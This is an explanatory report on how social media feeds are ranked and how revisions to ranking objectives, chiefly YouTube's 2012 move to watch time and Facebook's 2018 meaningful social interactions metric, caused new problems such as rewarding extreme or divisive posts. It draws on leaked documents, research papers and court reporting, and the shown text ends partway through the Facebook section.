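# How revised ranking objectives created new harms

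## How feeds are ranked and how a ranking objective is revised

A recommender system is software that picks items, such as posts, videos or products, from a large stock and puts them in order for each user. On a social media platform, the result is the feed, the column of posts that people scroll through. Most large platforms order the feed by a score. A system's *ranking objective* is the quantity it is designed to maximize when it orders items, and a *revision* is a change to the objective of a system already in use. Companies revise objectives for many reasons, sometimes to repair a harm that the old objective caused.

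Revisions to ranking objectives have a mixed history. YouTube moved from counting views to counting watch time in 2012. Facebook began to reward "meaningful social interactions" in 2018, adjusted the formula several times, and later reduced the reach of political posts. X, formerly Twitter, adopted the goal of "unregretted user-seconds". In 2025 OpenAI added users' ratings to the reward used to train ChatGPT. Each company could state the purpose of its change, but every change either caused new problems or drifted from that purpose. On the social media platforms, companies often changed only a few numbers in a formula.

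### From a stock of posts to a feed

In a paper for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, Edelson, Haugen and McCoy compared the feeds of Facebook, Reddit, TikTok, X and YouTube. They found that all five build a feed in the same three stages, selecting candidates, ranking them, and assembling the result.

Selection comes first because the ranking models are too slow to run on everything. A faster step narrows the pool, and it can be crude because it only has to keep promising items, not put them in order. According to Meta's *Facebook Video AI system*, a lightweight model keeps about 1,000 videos. Bekavac and Mayer (2026) read the recommendation code that X released in 2025 and report in *A Code-Level Audit of X* that about 1,700 posts are kept there, from accounts the user follows and accounts they don't. Instagram's last ranking stage handles only a few hundred items,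 according to *Baseline and Incremental* by Chen, Wang and colleagues at Meta (2026).

Next, a machine-learning model estimates how likely the user is to take each of several actions on each candidate post, such as liking it, replying to it, sharing it, hiding it, or watching it for more than ten seconds. The estimates are based on how similar users reacted to similar posts, and they are a poor guide to any one person. *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (Narayanan 2023), another essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, reports that users on most platforms engage with fewer than 1 in 100 recommended posts, and that even on TikTok the rate is only a little over 5 percent. Across millions of people, though, the estimates are accurate enough to determine which posts spread. Meta says Facebook runs more than 100 prediction models. Most predict actions, but one predicts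 whether the user would find the post "worth your time", a question Facebook asks people in surveys.

The system then has to turn a list of probabilities into one number. The standard way is a weighted sum:

$$\text{score}(u,i)=\sum_{a\in A} w_a\,P(a\mid u,i)$$

Here $u$ is the user, $i$ is the item, and $A$ is the set of actions $a$ that the platform predicts. $P(a\mid u,i)$ is the predicted probability that user $u$ will take action $a$ if shown item $i$. The system multiplies each prediction by $w_a$, the *weight* of that action, before adding it to the score. The item with the highest score goes to the top.

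Instagram and X use this formula. *An Industrial-Scale Sequential Recommender for LinkedIn Feed Ranking* (2026) describes the same formula at LinkedIn, where the actions include likes, comments, shares and "long dwell" (staying on a post past a certain time). Some terms in the sum are predicted amounts, such as seconds of viewing, rather than probabilities. A weight can also be negative, so that a predicted complaint lowers a post's score.

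*Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (Li and Gao, 2026) distinguishes the formula's probabilities, which are forecasts that can be right or wrong, from its weights, which are the platform's judgments about how much each reaction is worth. Data can help the platform choose weights only by showing which ones raise some other metric it has already decided to care about.

A small example shows how much hangs on that judgment. In the code that Twitter published in March 2023, a reply had a weight of 13.5, a repost 1.0 and a like 0.5. In August 2026 X published new weights, and the one for replies was down to 5.0. Take two posts with made-up predictions:

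| | P(like) | P(repost) | P(reply) | Score, reply weight 13.5 | Score, reply weight 5.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post A | 0.10 | 0.020 | 0.002 | 0.097 | 0.080 |
| Post B | 0.02 | 0.005 | 0.010 | 0.150 | 0.065 |

Under the 2023 weights, post B ranks first. Cut the reply weight and leave the rest alone, and post A overtakes it, although neither the posts nor the forecasts have changed. (X did not leave the rest alone. The headline of the report by Antipov (2026), in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, is that copying a post's link now counts for 40 times as much as a like.)

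Platforms adjust the scored list before showing it as a feed. They thin out runs of posts from the same author or group, insert advertisements, and apply multipliers to the scores. By default, X's 2025 code multiplies a post's score by 0.75 if the viewer does not follow the account that posted it, and by 0.75 again if the post is a reply, so a reply from an unfollowed account keeps 0.5625 of its score. Platforms also use multipliers on posts that they consider harmful or low-quality but do not want to delete. Lowering an item's score so that fewer people see it, without removing it, is called *demotion*.

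The effect of a demotion is hard to predict. Narayanan simulated a post that would have reached most of a network through resharing. Cutting each user's chance of seeing it by 10 percent made almost no difference, but a 20 percent cut reduced its reach tenfold, because users who don't see a post can't reshare it.

Real formulas are much messier than the one above. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024), a write-up of a workshop with staff from seven platforms, reports that the full formula often has hundreds of extra terms and context-dependent adjustments.

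### Why platforms rank by proxies

A company presumably wants people who keep coming back, advertisers who keep paying, and perhaps users who are better off for having the app, rather than replies for their own sake. None of these outcomes is visible when the system chooses between two posts. A click arrives within seconds and can be traced to one post, but whether a year on the platform did someone any good becomes clear, if ever, only after the year is over, when many thousands of ranking decisions have contributed to the result.

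Platforms use a *proxy*, a measurable quantity that stands in for a goal nobody can measure directly. The usual proxy is *engagement*, any score built from users' moment-to-moment actions, such as clicks, comments, shares or viewing time.

Engagement is a reasonable proxy for what benefits the business. In 2020 Facebook and Instagram gave some users a feed in roughly chronological order, and over the next three months those users spent 20 percent less time on Facebook and 10 percent less on Instagram, according to evidence collected by Cunningham and colleagues. But the proxy and the goal can diverge, and it can take a long time to notice. The same collection includes an experiment in which Facebook removed some of the quality terms, such as penalties for clickbait, from the formula for a random group of users. After a month these users were more active than everyone else, viewing about 0.4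 percent more posts. Judged by that month alone, the penalties would have seemed bad for Facebook, but after two years the users without them were less active than everyone else.

Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once it becomes a target. Suppose the posts with the most comments on a platform are mostly ones that people were glad to read, and the platform starts ranking posts by predicted comments. Any post that draws comments then rises in the feed, even if the comments are a quarrel. People who post for a living soon notice which posts do well and write more like them. The number of comments goes up, but it becomes a less reliable sign that people were glad to read a post.

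TikTok's ranking may favor very short videos because they are easier to finish. The company's documentation describes watching a video to the end as a strong signal of interest, and Narayanan observes that clips under 15 seconds continued to dominate the platform after TikTok lifted its limit on length. This evidence is indirect, since people may simply like short clips.

Using many proxies at once probably helps but does not remove the problem. Meta says it combines so many models because no single prediction is a perfect gauge of value. A post that scores well on one measure by accident is unlikely to do so on all of them. But in a weighted sum every action trades off against every other at a fixed rate, as Li and Gao stress, so enough of one reaction makes up for the complete absence of another.

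### How a company makes and approves a revision

Changing the formula is easy. On Instagram, the scoring rule is an explicit formula, separate from the models that supply the predictions, so engineers can add a term through a configuration change in hours and undo it just as fast. Platforms change their weights often. Twitter had already updated its published weights once when the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* described them. Many revisions are *patches*, narrow changes, such as a penalty for one type of post, meant to remove one observed fault.

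The process usually starts with someone proposing a new signal or a different weight. The company may then check the idea against logged data to see whether it is worth testing. Next, it runs an *A/B test*, in which it gives the change to a random group of users and compares them with a group that did not get it. Because users are assigned at random, a difference between the groups that is too large to be luck must come from the change.

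What the company compares depends on the level at which it is looking. Cunningham and colleagues separate four things that people may mean when they say that a platform "maximises" something:

- the goals of the whole company, such as daily users or revenue;
- the goals of a team over 6 to 12 months, which it measures against users who got none of its new features;
- the metrics that decide whether to launch a change, typically after a test of one or two weeks;
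- the terms and weights in the ranking formula.

A revision alters the formula, and managers approve it on the launch metrics. Everyone hopes that the company's goals will follow.

Launch metrics rarely all move in the same direction, so approving a change usually means accepting a loss on one metric for a gain on another. Chen and colleagues describe a case at Instagram, where a new term in the ranking objective rewarded posts on which the viewer was likely to tap "See more", a request for more posts like a recommended one. In the test, the term raised a measure of interest in posts from unfamiliar accounts by 0.63 percent and lowered the time people spent in the feed by 0.118 percent. Instagram launched it. The data could not show whether the gain justified the loss, and other managers could have rejected the change.

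Two further details from Instagram suggest caution about launch results. One term was launched on the basis of a 0.066 percent gain in sessions, or separate visits to the app. Eight weeks later the gain had vanished, although the term still had its effect on time spent. Chen and colleagues attribute this to retuning of the surrounding weights, which interact, so each new term changes the effect of all the others. They also note that launch measurements generally overstate gains, because a change is more likely to be launched if chance has inflated its result. In addition, a team that tracks many metrics can nearly always find one that improved, unless it decides in advance which ones a change must move. Chen and colleagues did this in a later study of six terms, because about fourteen of its 270 comparisons would have looked significant by chance alone.

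### How to judge a revision

A successful launch shows that a change moved the metrics managers were looking at. Whether the change repaired anything depends on the answers to four questions.

1. **What harm did the company mean to fix?** Documents from the time are better evidence here than later explanations, since a company can rediscover its motives once it knows how things turned out.
2. **Did that harm fall?** The answer has to come from something other than the new score. If a platform stops rewarding clicks and clicks go down, the formula is working as written, and users may be no happier.
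3. **Did a new harm appear?** It may turn up in a place that no launch metric covers, for instance among the people who write posts, or in a country where the company did little testing.
4. **How strong is the evidence that the revision caused the change?** Feeds, users and the news all change together, and a harm that grew after a revision did not necessarily grow because of it.

The fourth question depends heavily on who is reporting and how they know.

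Leaked documents show what staff measured, feared and proposed when writing for each other. The main source is the internal Facebook files that Frances Haugen, a former employee and co-author of the five-platform comparison, made public in 2021. Leaked documents sometimes contain the results of experiments that the company never published. But a proposal in a memo may never have been adopted, and the record is incomplete. Narayanan found few documents on Facebook's formula from after the first half of 2020 and could not tell whether major changes followed.

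Company statements are useful for dates and declared purposes but much less useful for judging effects, because the company chooses what to disclose. Meta says it withholds detail about how it identifies problematic posts so that bad actors cannot exploit it. Bekavac and Mayer used X's announcements only to decide which parts of the code to inspect, and based no finding about the code on them. Published code is better evidence but is also incomplete. X's 2025 release listed 30 ranking weights, all with a default of zero, and the working values were kept elsewhere. X had published weights in 2023 and did so again in August 2026, but outsiders still cannot confirm that the published code is the code that runs.

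In an observational study, researchers watch what a platform does without controlling it, for example by comparing posts from before and after a revision. They can establish that something changed, but they have trouble establishing why, because an election or another product change may fall in the same month. Companies have the same difficulty with their own data. Cunningham and colleagues note that observational estimates of each weight's effect are precise but biased by unseen differences between users, and that this bias is hard to remove.

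Randomised experiments are the best evidence of causation, whether the company or outsiders run them, though they can miss effects that spread from one user to another. Leaks and press releases can also report experiments. A leaked report of an A/B test is better evidence than a leaked opinion, and a company's press release about its own A/B test is more trustworthy if the company also publishes the results that got worse. Even a good experiment measures a change against the ranking formula in use that week, and the formula changes quickly, as shown by the Instagram term that lost its gain in eight weeks.

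## YouTube replaces views with watch time, 2012 to the present

In 2011 YouTube launched a machine-learning system that ranked recommended videos to maximize views, and views climbed. Cristos Goodrow, the engineer who had taken over search and recommendations early that year, told Businessworld reporter Tandon that his team was very happy with the result until it looked at whole visits. Some of the visits with the most views "seemed to be the worst experiences for the viewers".

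One visitor searched for a boxing match. The top result had an enticing thumbnail, the still image that advertises a video, but the video showed someone talking about the fight. The visitor gave up within a minute, tried another, and clicked on four videos before reaching the match. Every click counted as a view, so ranking misleading videos above the match raised the system's score.

Goodrow proposed counting watch time instead of views. According to the blog post *OKR's, YouTube and the Danger of Unintended Consequences*, which draws on John Doerr's book *Measure What Matters*, he wrote to YouTube's leadership in September 2011: "All other things being equal, our goal is to increase [video] watch time". He reasoned, as he later told Tandon, that people's time is precious to them, so if they spend more of it on YouTube they must be getting more value from it. The change also suited the business,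 because longer viewing gives YouTube more chances to show advertisements (Business Insider India, *The 'terrifying' moment in 2012 when YouTube changed its entire philosophy*, 2015).

YouTube made the switch on March 15, 2012, and daily views fell by about 20 percent at once.

### How expected watch time works

The new objective asks how many minutes of viewing a recommendation will produce on average, counting the people who ignore it as zero. For user $u$ and video $i$:

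$$E[T\mid u,i]=P(\text{click}\mid u,i)\times E[\text{minutes watched}\mid \text{click},u,i]$$

Suppose YouTube can recommend any of three videos to people who searched for a fight. The figures are made up.

| Video | Clicks per 1,000 showings | Minutes watched per click | Total minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A man talks about the fight, behind a thumbnail of a knockout | 100 | 0.5 | 50 |
| Footage of the fight | 40 | 6 | 240 |
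| An hour-long video claiming that the fight was fixed | 20 | 15 | 300 |

Ranking by minutes watched instead of clicks moves the decoy from first place to last, as YouTube intended. But the video claiming the fight was fixed now ranks above the footage, because a few people find it absorbing and the formula doesn't account for whether its claim is true.

*Deep neural networks for YouTube recommendations* (2016), which covers a paper by the Google engineers Covington, Adams and Sargin, explains how the system learned to predict this quantity using weighted logistic regression. An ordinary logistic regression estimates the odds of a click, which are clicked showings divided by unclicked ones. The engineers instead weighted each clicked showing by the time the person spent watching and gave each unclicked showing a weight of one. The model's odds therefore become total watch time divided by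 the number of unclicked showings. For the fight footage in the table, that is 240/960, or 0.25, very close to the true average of 0.24 minutes per showing. The approximation works because people ignore most recommendations. The final ranking score was generally a simple function of this estimate, and engineers kept adjusting the function after A/B tests, according to a passage from the paper quoted in Tubefilter's *Reverse Engineering The YouTube Algorithm* (2017).

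### What happened to clickbait and to viewing time

YouTube explained the change to video creators in a 2012 post, *Why We Focus on Watch Time*. It said the old system had rewarded videos for attracting clicks, for example with "cleavage thumbnails." The new one favored videos that increased the time a viewer would spend on YouTube, both on the next video and on those that followed. This target is broader than the formula above because it also credits a video for viewing time later in the session.

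A few creators were already shortening their videos to raise retention, the share of a video that the average viewer watches. YouTube told them this would not help, because it was rewarding longer sessions, not high percentages. Others were making their videos longer, and YouTube warned them that it is harder to hold an audience through a long video. The warning was sound for a creator with three minutes of material, but creators with more still had an incentive to make longer videos, because a three-minute video can generate at most three minutes of its own watch time per viewing.

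Creators who had relied on decoys lost a great deal. Goodrow remembered a call from one who had quit a job to make such videos and could no longer pay the mortgage.

The original type of clickbait probably declined. Views fell by a fifth, but Goodrow says that just as many people visited as before and that watch time grew, as one would expect if viewers were reaching the right video in fewer clicks. Tandon reports that most videos with misleading thumbnails and titles started to disappear. Nearly all of this evidence comes from YouTube, which gave no count of misleading thumbnails before and after the change. The drop in views is weak evidence by itself, since YouTube had just stopped rewarding views.

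The problem also came back in other forms. In *On YouTube's recommendation system*, a 2021 post on the company's blog, Goodrow wrote that in 2015 YouTube noticed sensational tabloid videos on people's homepages and began to demote them. In a September 2026 interview reported by PPC Land, Todd Beaupré, a senior director at YouTube, described how a viewer can sit through a video waiting for a payoff that never arrives, while every minute adds to the video's watch time.

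In its 2012 post, YouTube reported over 4 billion hours of viewing a month, or roughly 130 million a day. It then set a goal of a billion hours a day by the end of 2016. According to Shortform's summary of Doerr's book, the team reached the goal that October, after making about 150 changes that year that each added around 0.2 percent. Compounded, those would add about 35 percent. The team accepted some losses of watch time for the sake of better videos, but it calculated the loss each time. YouTube (2017) announced the billion hours as a milestone in an effort that began when it chose watch time over views.

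The new objective does not explain all of this. Tandon reports that in one year in the middle of the period, hours watched rose 60 percent and daily viewers rose 40 percent. If the two figures cover the same months, time per viewer rose by only about 14 percent, and most of the growth came from a larger audience. Viewing on phones doubled in the same year.

### Satisfaction surveys and borderline videos

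By the late 2010s, critics charged that YouTube's use of watch time rewarded extreme and conspiratorial videos. Bergen and Shaw (2019), in *YouTube Now Tracks 'Quality Watch Time'*, report that critics inside and outside the company blamed the focus on watch time for outlandish and offensive material. The argument, also given in the last row of the table, is that a video that persuades a viewer of a hidden plot may keep that viewer watching for a long time and lead to another video on the same theme.

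YouTube responded with a broader measure of what viewers want and a separate penalty for videos it considers harmful. A spokeswoman told Bergen and Shaw that the broader measure dated from 2016, when the company changed its recommendation algorithm to "focus on satisfaction", measured by surveys, shares, likes and dislikes. YouTube was also trying to reach a billion hours that year. In a January blog post recounting the history, YouTube (2019) said it had moved to "viewer satisfaction instead of views", with "time well spent" as one of the measures. In the 2012 post, YouTube had treated more viewing as a sign that people were happier, without mentioning whether the time was well spent.

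*Recommending What Video to Watch Next* (Zhao, Hong and colleagues, 2019) describes how Google engineers built satisfaction into the model that suggests videos to someone already watching one. The model predicts engagement, such as clicks and time spent, and satisfaction, such as likes, ratings and dismissals of a suggestion. It then multiplies the weighted predictions, whereas Instagram, X and LinkedIn add them. Engineers tune the weights by hand so that the model does well on both engagement and satisfaction.

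A live test on YouTube compared two neural network designs. The best version of the newer design raised time spent on recommended videos by 0.45 percent and a satisfaction measure based on survey ratings by 3.07 percent, while enlarging the older design raised them by 0.1 percent and 1.89 percent. The newer design lets each prediction draw on different parts of the network, which helps when the behaviors being predicted conflict. Because the test compared designs, the gains don't measure the benefit of adding satisfaction to the objective. The test is good evidence that YouTube learned to predict satisfaction better, but it reveals little about the weight YouTube gave satisfaction relative to time.

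YouTube used surveys to create another metric, "valued watchtime". Goodrow explained in 2021 that YouTube asks some viewers to rate a video from one to five stars and counts the time as valued only if they give it four or five. Most people never answer, so a model predicts their ratings, and YouTube withholds some real answers from training to check the predictions.

This addresses the problem of the viewer who stays up late watching random videos and regrets it, an example Goodrow took from his own life, but it does much less about falsehood. Becca Lewis, a researcher at Stanford, pointed out to Bergen and Shaw that the latest five videos from Red Ice TV, a channel whose critics accuse it of promoting white supremacy, had more than 30 times as many likes as dislikes. People who seek out extremist videos tend to like them. Goodrow conceded that someone may be very satisfied by a video claiming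 that the Earth is flat, and that YouTube still does not want to recommend it.

YouTube also demotes some videos regardless of what viewers report about them. In January 2019 it announced that it would begin reducing recommendations of "borderline" content, which comes close to breaking its rules without doing so. Human evaluators judge whether a video is inaccurate, deceptive, intolerant or potentially harmful. YouTube uses their judgments to train a classifier that scores videos across the site, and the recommender demotes those the classifier labels borderline.

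YouTube reports that US viewers spent 70 percent less time on borderline videos recommended from channels they did not subscribe to. According to a company fact sheet, the demotion had reached every market by March 2021. In the post, Goodrow put viewing of borderline videos through recommendations at "significantly below 1%", with a goal of less than 0.5 percent of all views.

The reported drop is so large that it is hard to believe nothing changed, but the measure is narrow. YouTube decides what is borderline, and if it measured the drop with the same classifier that applies the penalty, any video the classifier misses is neither penalized nor counted. The figure also leaves out views from subscriptions, searches and links from other sites, and Goodrow acknowledged that most views of borderline videos came from sources other than recommendations to non-subscribers. Even half a percent is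 a lot on a site this large. If hours divide in the same way as views, it would be 5 million of every billion hours watched.

In April 2019 Bergen and Shaw reported, citing people familiar with the company's plans, that YouTube had introduced two internal metrics in the previous two years. One was total time on the site, including time spent reading and writing comments. The other was "quality watch time", which was supposed to identify videos that did something more constructive than keep people on their phones. The metrics also affected search results, advertising and creators' pay, yet YouTube had not settled how to calculate quality watch time. It declined to comment on the metrics and did not say whether it had abandoned plain watch time. Quality watch time may have become "valued watchtime", although Goodrow's post does not connect the two.

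### What audits of the recommendations found

Outside researchers have tested the charge that YouTube's recommendations promote extremism mainly with sock puppets, automated browsers that pose as users. In a typical audit, the puppets watch left-leaning or right-leaning videos while researchers record how the recommendations change. Sock puppets allow clean comparisons, but they follow a script instead of choosing what to click as real people do.

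The audits published before 2025 disagree, and they describe versions of the system that YouTube has since changed. *Auditing the Impact of Cross-Site Web Tracking on YouTube Political and Misinformation* (Chouaki, Nazir and Siby, 2026) summarizes two from 2023. Ibrahim and colleagues found that recommendations could pull users away from extreme videos, and that they leaned left even for a user with no history. Haroon and colleagues found that YouTube recommended ideologically matching videos to partisan users. Research reported in Popular Science's *YouTube's extremist rabbit holes are deep but narrow* partly reconciles these findings. It found that most users did not see hateful videos, but that YouTube could strengthen the echo chambers of those who did.

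Researchers have recently moved away from asking simply whether the algorithm radicalizes people. Chouaki and colleagues asked whether reading news elsewhere on the web affects YouTube's recommendations, since Google can follow people across sites that use its services. They ran 100 logged-out sock puppets, each of which first watched a sports video so that YouTube would show it a homepage. In the design, puppets then read 20 news articles a day for five days, some in Chrome, which allowed tracking, and some in Brave, which blocked it.

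With tracking allowed, the recommended videos became slightly more similar to claims that the fact-checking site PolitiFact had rated false, by an average of 0.0134 on a textual similarity scale with a maximum of 1. Users of the Brave browser saw no such increase. This preliminary result suggests that browsing history affects recommendations, but a video debunking a false claim may resemble the claim as closely as a video promoting it.

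Cakmak and Agarwal (2025), in *A Keyframe-Based Approach for Auditing Bias in YouTube Shorts Recommendations*, followed chains of recommendations in Shorts, YouTube's feed of brief vertical videos. They captioned still frames from each video to compare what the videos showed. Topics drifted along the chains, and the pattern differed between politically sensitive and general starting points. Drift away from a political topic is almost the opposite of a rabbit hole, but it raises the question of what the system filters out.

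The most detailed recent study, *Examining the Role of YouTube Production and Consumption Dynamics on the Formation* (Chandio and Nithyanand, 2026), followed real people rather than sock-puppet accounts. It surveyed 1,100 US adults in August 2021 and again a year later, and collected their YouTube histories in between. The surveys asked how far participants would support lawbreaking or violence on behalf of their views on issues such as abortion and immigration. After dropping people with too little viewing to analyze, the researchers compared 52 who had become markedly more extreme with 286 who had not.

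The first group watched videos with 6.8 percent more angry language and 13 percent more grievance language. The channels they favored used 39.8 percent more angry language than the channels they watched less than expected. But 70 percent of the favored channels were news channels, including CNN, Fox and MSNBC, compared with 34 percent of the others, so part of the gap may be the difference between news and entertainment. The group's exposure to anger also fell by 31 percent over the year in which its members became more extreme.

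Chandio and Nithyanand then tested which came first, angry videos or angry viewing. In the more extreme group, each predicted the other about three days later, which is consistent with creators and audiences reinforcing each other's anger. For language about power and about out-groups, production predicted viewing, but viewing did not predict production. They do not claim that one caused the other. They also chose the time lag that gave the strongest result for each comparison, which makes a chance finding more likely. The study did not separate videos that YouTube recommended from videos people found for themselves, so its results do not show what the ranking contributed.

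None of this evidence traces extremism to YouTube's 2012 switch from views to watch time. That would require an A/B test of the two objectives, and the old system is gone. By the time of these audits, YouTube had also added satisfaction signals and demoted borderline videos, so an audit that finds little extremism today may do so because those later changes worked.

Optimizing for watch time plausibly made extremism worse for a minority of viewers, though how much worse is unknown. YouTube has offered some evidence that watch time was not to blame. Goodrow wrote that total watch time rose by 0.5 percent over two and a half months when the company demoted salacious and tabloid videos, and that flat-Earth videos get far fewer views on average than videos that say the Earth is round. If that is right, a system that optimized watch time over a long enough period would have demoted the tabloid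 videos without a separate rule, much as Facebook's penalties for clickbait increased activity after two years. But this argument relies on averages, while the recommender ranks videos for one person at a time. Goodrow also reported that borderline videos satisfy a very small portion of viewers, and a system maximizing each person's watch time would tend to find those viewers and keep recommending such videos to them.

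### What YouTube says it optimizes now

YouTube no longer describes watch time as its objective. In 2021 Goodrow told Tubefilter that satisfaction was the most important thing for the recommendation system "after responsibility". The company's help pages say the algorithm aims to help viewers find videos they want to watch and to "maximize long-term viewer satisfaction". Another help page says YouTube uses surveys to measure satisfaction and "not just watch time". YouTube also says it considers a channel's reputation and quality, with the help of outside evaluators.

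Beaupré gave the fullest recent account in the 2026 interview. He said that YouTube aims for long-term user value, judged by whether people come back and feel that YouTube delivered, and that "no metric on its own is a good indicator of value". The weight given to each metric varies between people, and for the same person from one moment to the next. Watch time may matter more on a television, while a like or dislike may matter more on a phone, where it takes less effort.

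These statements establish YouTube's declared goal, but not how much watch time still counts, because YouTube does not publish its ranking weights. YouTube still uses watch time per impression to pick the winner when creators test alternative titles for a video. The Mozilla Foundation, which campaigns on internet issues, argues that YouTube still puts engagement ahead of people's well-being.

In 2026, a Los Angeles court heard a case brought by a 20-year-old woman who had started using YouTube at six. Her lawyer confronted Goodrow with the billion-hour goal, and he replied that YouTube "is not designed to maximise time", according to The Star's *YouTube exec says goal was viewer value not addiction* (2026). Internal documents shown at the trial discussed the platform's addictive features, as ABA Journal's *On witness stand, YouTube VP says his kids watch 5 to 6* reports. In March the jury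 found that negligence by YouTube and Meta had been a substantial factor in harming the woman. It awarded $3 million in damages and recommended another $3 million in punitive damages. YouTube has appealed, according to ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026).

Of the harms that people attribute to watch time, excessive viewing is the most directly connected to it, because a system that maximizes hours will favor an hour the viewer regrets as readily as one the viewer values. Attributing extremism to watch time requires further assumptions about which videos keep which viewers watching. Still, the verdict does not establish how much the ranking objective contributed to the woman's excessive viewing. Her lawyers concentrated on design features such as autoplay, which starts the next video without a click, and a jury's finding about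 one person cannot separate the effect of autoplay from that of YouTube's ranking.

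## Facebook adopts meaningful social interactions, 2018

YouTube had switched to watch time on the theory that people who spend longer on a site get more out of it. By January 2018, Facebook's managers no longer believed this about their own service. That month Adam Mosseri, who ran News Feed, Facebook's main feed, told CNN that the company was "slightly overvaluing" time spent there and undervaluing people's meaningful interactions with each other. Metz (2021) quotes the interview in *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, an account of leaked internal notes about the change.

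The new metric, *meaningful social interactions* (MSI), was a weighted sum of reactions, comments, reshares and similar actions, adjusted for how close the people were to each other. Facebook announced it on January 11, 2018, and began to rank posts in News Feed by how much MSI each would produce.

### Two reasons for the change

Facebook's public reason for the change was well-being. A month earlier, two of its researchers, Ginsberg and Burke (2017), had written in *Hard Questions*, on Facebook's site, that whether time on social media is bad for people depends on how they use it. They said that people who read a lot without interacting tend to feel worse afterward. They cited an experiment on University of Michigan students, which McIntyre (2017) quotes in *Is Spending Time on Social Media Bad for Us?*. Students randomly assigned to read Facebook for ten minutes felt worse by the end of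 the day than those assigned to post or chat with friends there.

Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, used the same distinction in January. Nieman Lab (2018) reported that he promised fewer posts from businesses, brands and media because, he said, watching video or reading news is too often "just a passive experience". BusinessMirror's *What truly matters in life* quotes him writing that he wanted to make sure that "Facebook is time well spent". Tristan Harris, a former design ethicist at Google, had already co-founded a campaign called "Time Well Spent" against apps designed to capture as much attention as possible. Zuckerberg presented the change as a sacrifice and said he expected time on Facebook to fall.

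The research did not fully support the change. The Michigan students posted or talked to friends, but the experiment did not compare friendly exchanges with quarrels under news stories. Zuckerberg wrote only that connecting with people "correlates with" long-term well-being, according to WGBH's *We're Spending Less Time on Facebook and Mark Zuckerberg Says That's Great* (2018).

Facebook also had a commercial reason for the change. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021), a Wall Street Journal report based on leaked memos and training videos, describes the company's worry that users were interacting less. Comments, likes and reshares fell through 2017. "Original broadcast" posts, in which people share their own words or photos, had been declining for years despite Facebook's efforts to stop the decline. Staff feared that people might eventually leave.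 They never established the cause, but concluded that the spread of video and other professional content was probably part of it.

An employee said in one training video that the company had an "ethical duty" not to turn users into zombies with too much video, and that people would probably leave an app that was bad for them. Zuckerberg was also open about the business case. WGBH quotes him as saying that time people spend interacting in News Feed is more profitable than time they spend passively watching.

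Facebook's managers were probably sincere in worrying about both falling comments and users' moods. For most posts, the two concerns supported the same ranking decision. They conflicted when a post started a long argument, which increased comments but could make users feel worse.

### How the MSI score worked

Facebook's News Feed team settled on the goal in November 2017, and Metz reports that staff had a first version of the metric ready by the end of December. To set the weights, they surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries about what feedback they found meaningful to give and receive. The answers depended more on who was interacting than on what they did. Many people put a low value on having their posts reshared because they saw a reshare as something between the sharer and the sharer's friends.

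Staff also used experiments that gave some posts a few more likes and others a few more comments. From these they predicted how many more original posts people would write after getting each kind of feedback. The weights were therefore based partly on what would get people to post again, which was the internal goal. Jenna Burrell of Data & Society, a research nonprofit, told Metz that the leaked note mentions no questions about the content of posts or comments. A Facebook spokeswoman replied that MSI was based on substantial research and that the company had tested it at three strengths on some users before launch.

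The weights for the first half of 2018 were:

| Interaction | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Reaction emoji, such as "love" or "angry" | 5 |
| Reshare without added text | 5 |
| "Significant" comment, message or reshare | 30 |

The two press accounts agree on these figures but differ on event invitations. Metz reports 15 points for a reply, while Hagey and Horwitz report 30 for an RSVP. A comment counted as "significant" if it had at least five different tokens, which are roughly words, so an abusive comment could qualify as easily as a condolence.

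Facebook then multiplied the points by a number based on how close the two people were. The multiplier was 0.5 for members of the same group and 0.3 for strangers.

The points measured interactions that had already happened. To rank posts, the system had to apply them to predictions. Narayanan, in the essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, pieced together the ranking formula from the leaked documents and Facebook's public descriptions. In the notation used earlier, it is roughly

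$$\text{MSI}(u,i)=c(u,i)\sum_{a\in A} w_a\,P(a\mid u,i)$$

where $c(u,i)$ is the adjustment for how close user $u$ is to the person who posted item $i$. The rest is the ordinary weighted sum.

In principle, the adjustment should be unnecessary, because a model that predicts people's responses will learn if they respond more to friends than to brands. Narayanan interprets it as an attempt to counteract the effects of optimizing for engagement. It favors friends and family, even if that reduces engagement in the short term, in the hope of long-term satisfaction that the system cannot measure.

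Take two posts from equally close friends, so that $c$ is 1 for both. The probabilities are invented.

| | P(like) | P(emoji reaction) | P(significant comment) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Family photo | 0.20 | 0.02 ("love") | 0.01 | 0.20 + 0.10 + 0.30 = 0.60 |
| Divisive post | 0.05 | 0.04 ("angry") | 0.03 | 0.05 + 0.20 + 0.90 = 1.15 |

The photo is four times as likely to get a like, but the divisive post scores almost twice as high, and 0.90 of its 1.15 points come from comments. Because a comment has a weight of 30, a lead of half a percentage point in comments cancels a lead of 15 percentage points in likes. One post draws love and the other anger, but this doesn't affect their scores because every reaction emoji had the same weight in 2018.

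The example depends on the two friends being equally close. The divisive post's score would fall to 0.575 if a fellow group member wrote it and to 0.345 if a stranger did, so the photo would come first in either case. In theory, the adjustment for closeness kept most posts by people who weren't friends from outranking family photos.

Publishers and politicians could still gain reach under MSI when users reshared their posts. According to a leaked document quoted in *Ranking for engagement* (Germano, Gómez and Sobbrio, 2026), MSI gave no credit for a user's own like on a post from the New York Times or Donald Trump, for example. Public posts earned their score mainly through *downstream MSI*, the part of the formula that rewarded a post for interactions predicted further along a chain of reshares. The system estimated whether a user would reshare the post and how much the user's friends would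 then react, comment and reshare. Much of that activity would take place among friends, whose interactions Facebook valued most. To reach people, a publisher therefore needed posts that users would reshare and their friends would respond to. Facebook later reduced this part of the score for some topics.

### What Facebook's staff found

By the company's own measures, the change did much of what managers wanted. Hagey and Horwitz report that in tests in August 2018, time on the platform declined, as Zuckerberg had predicted, while comments fell more slowly and the number of daily users mostly improved. The slower decline in comments was a modest success, given that the formula gave a comment 30 times the weight of a like.

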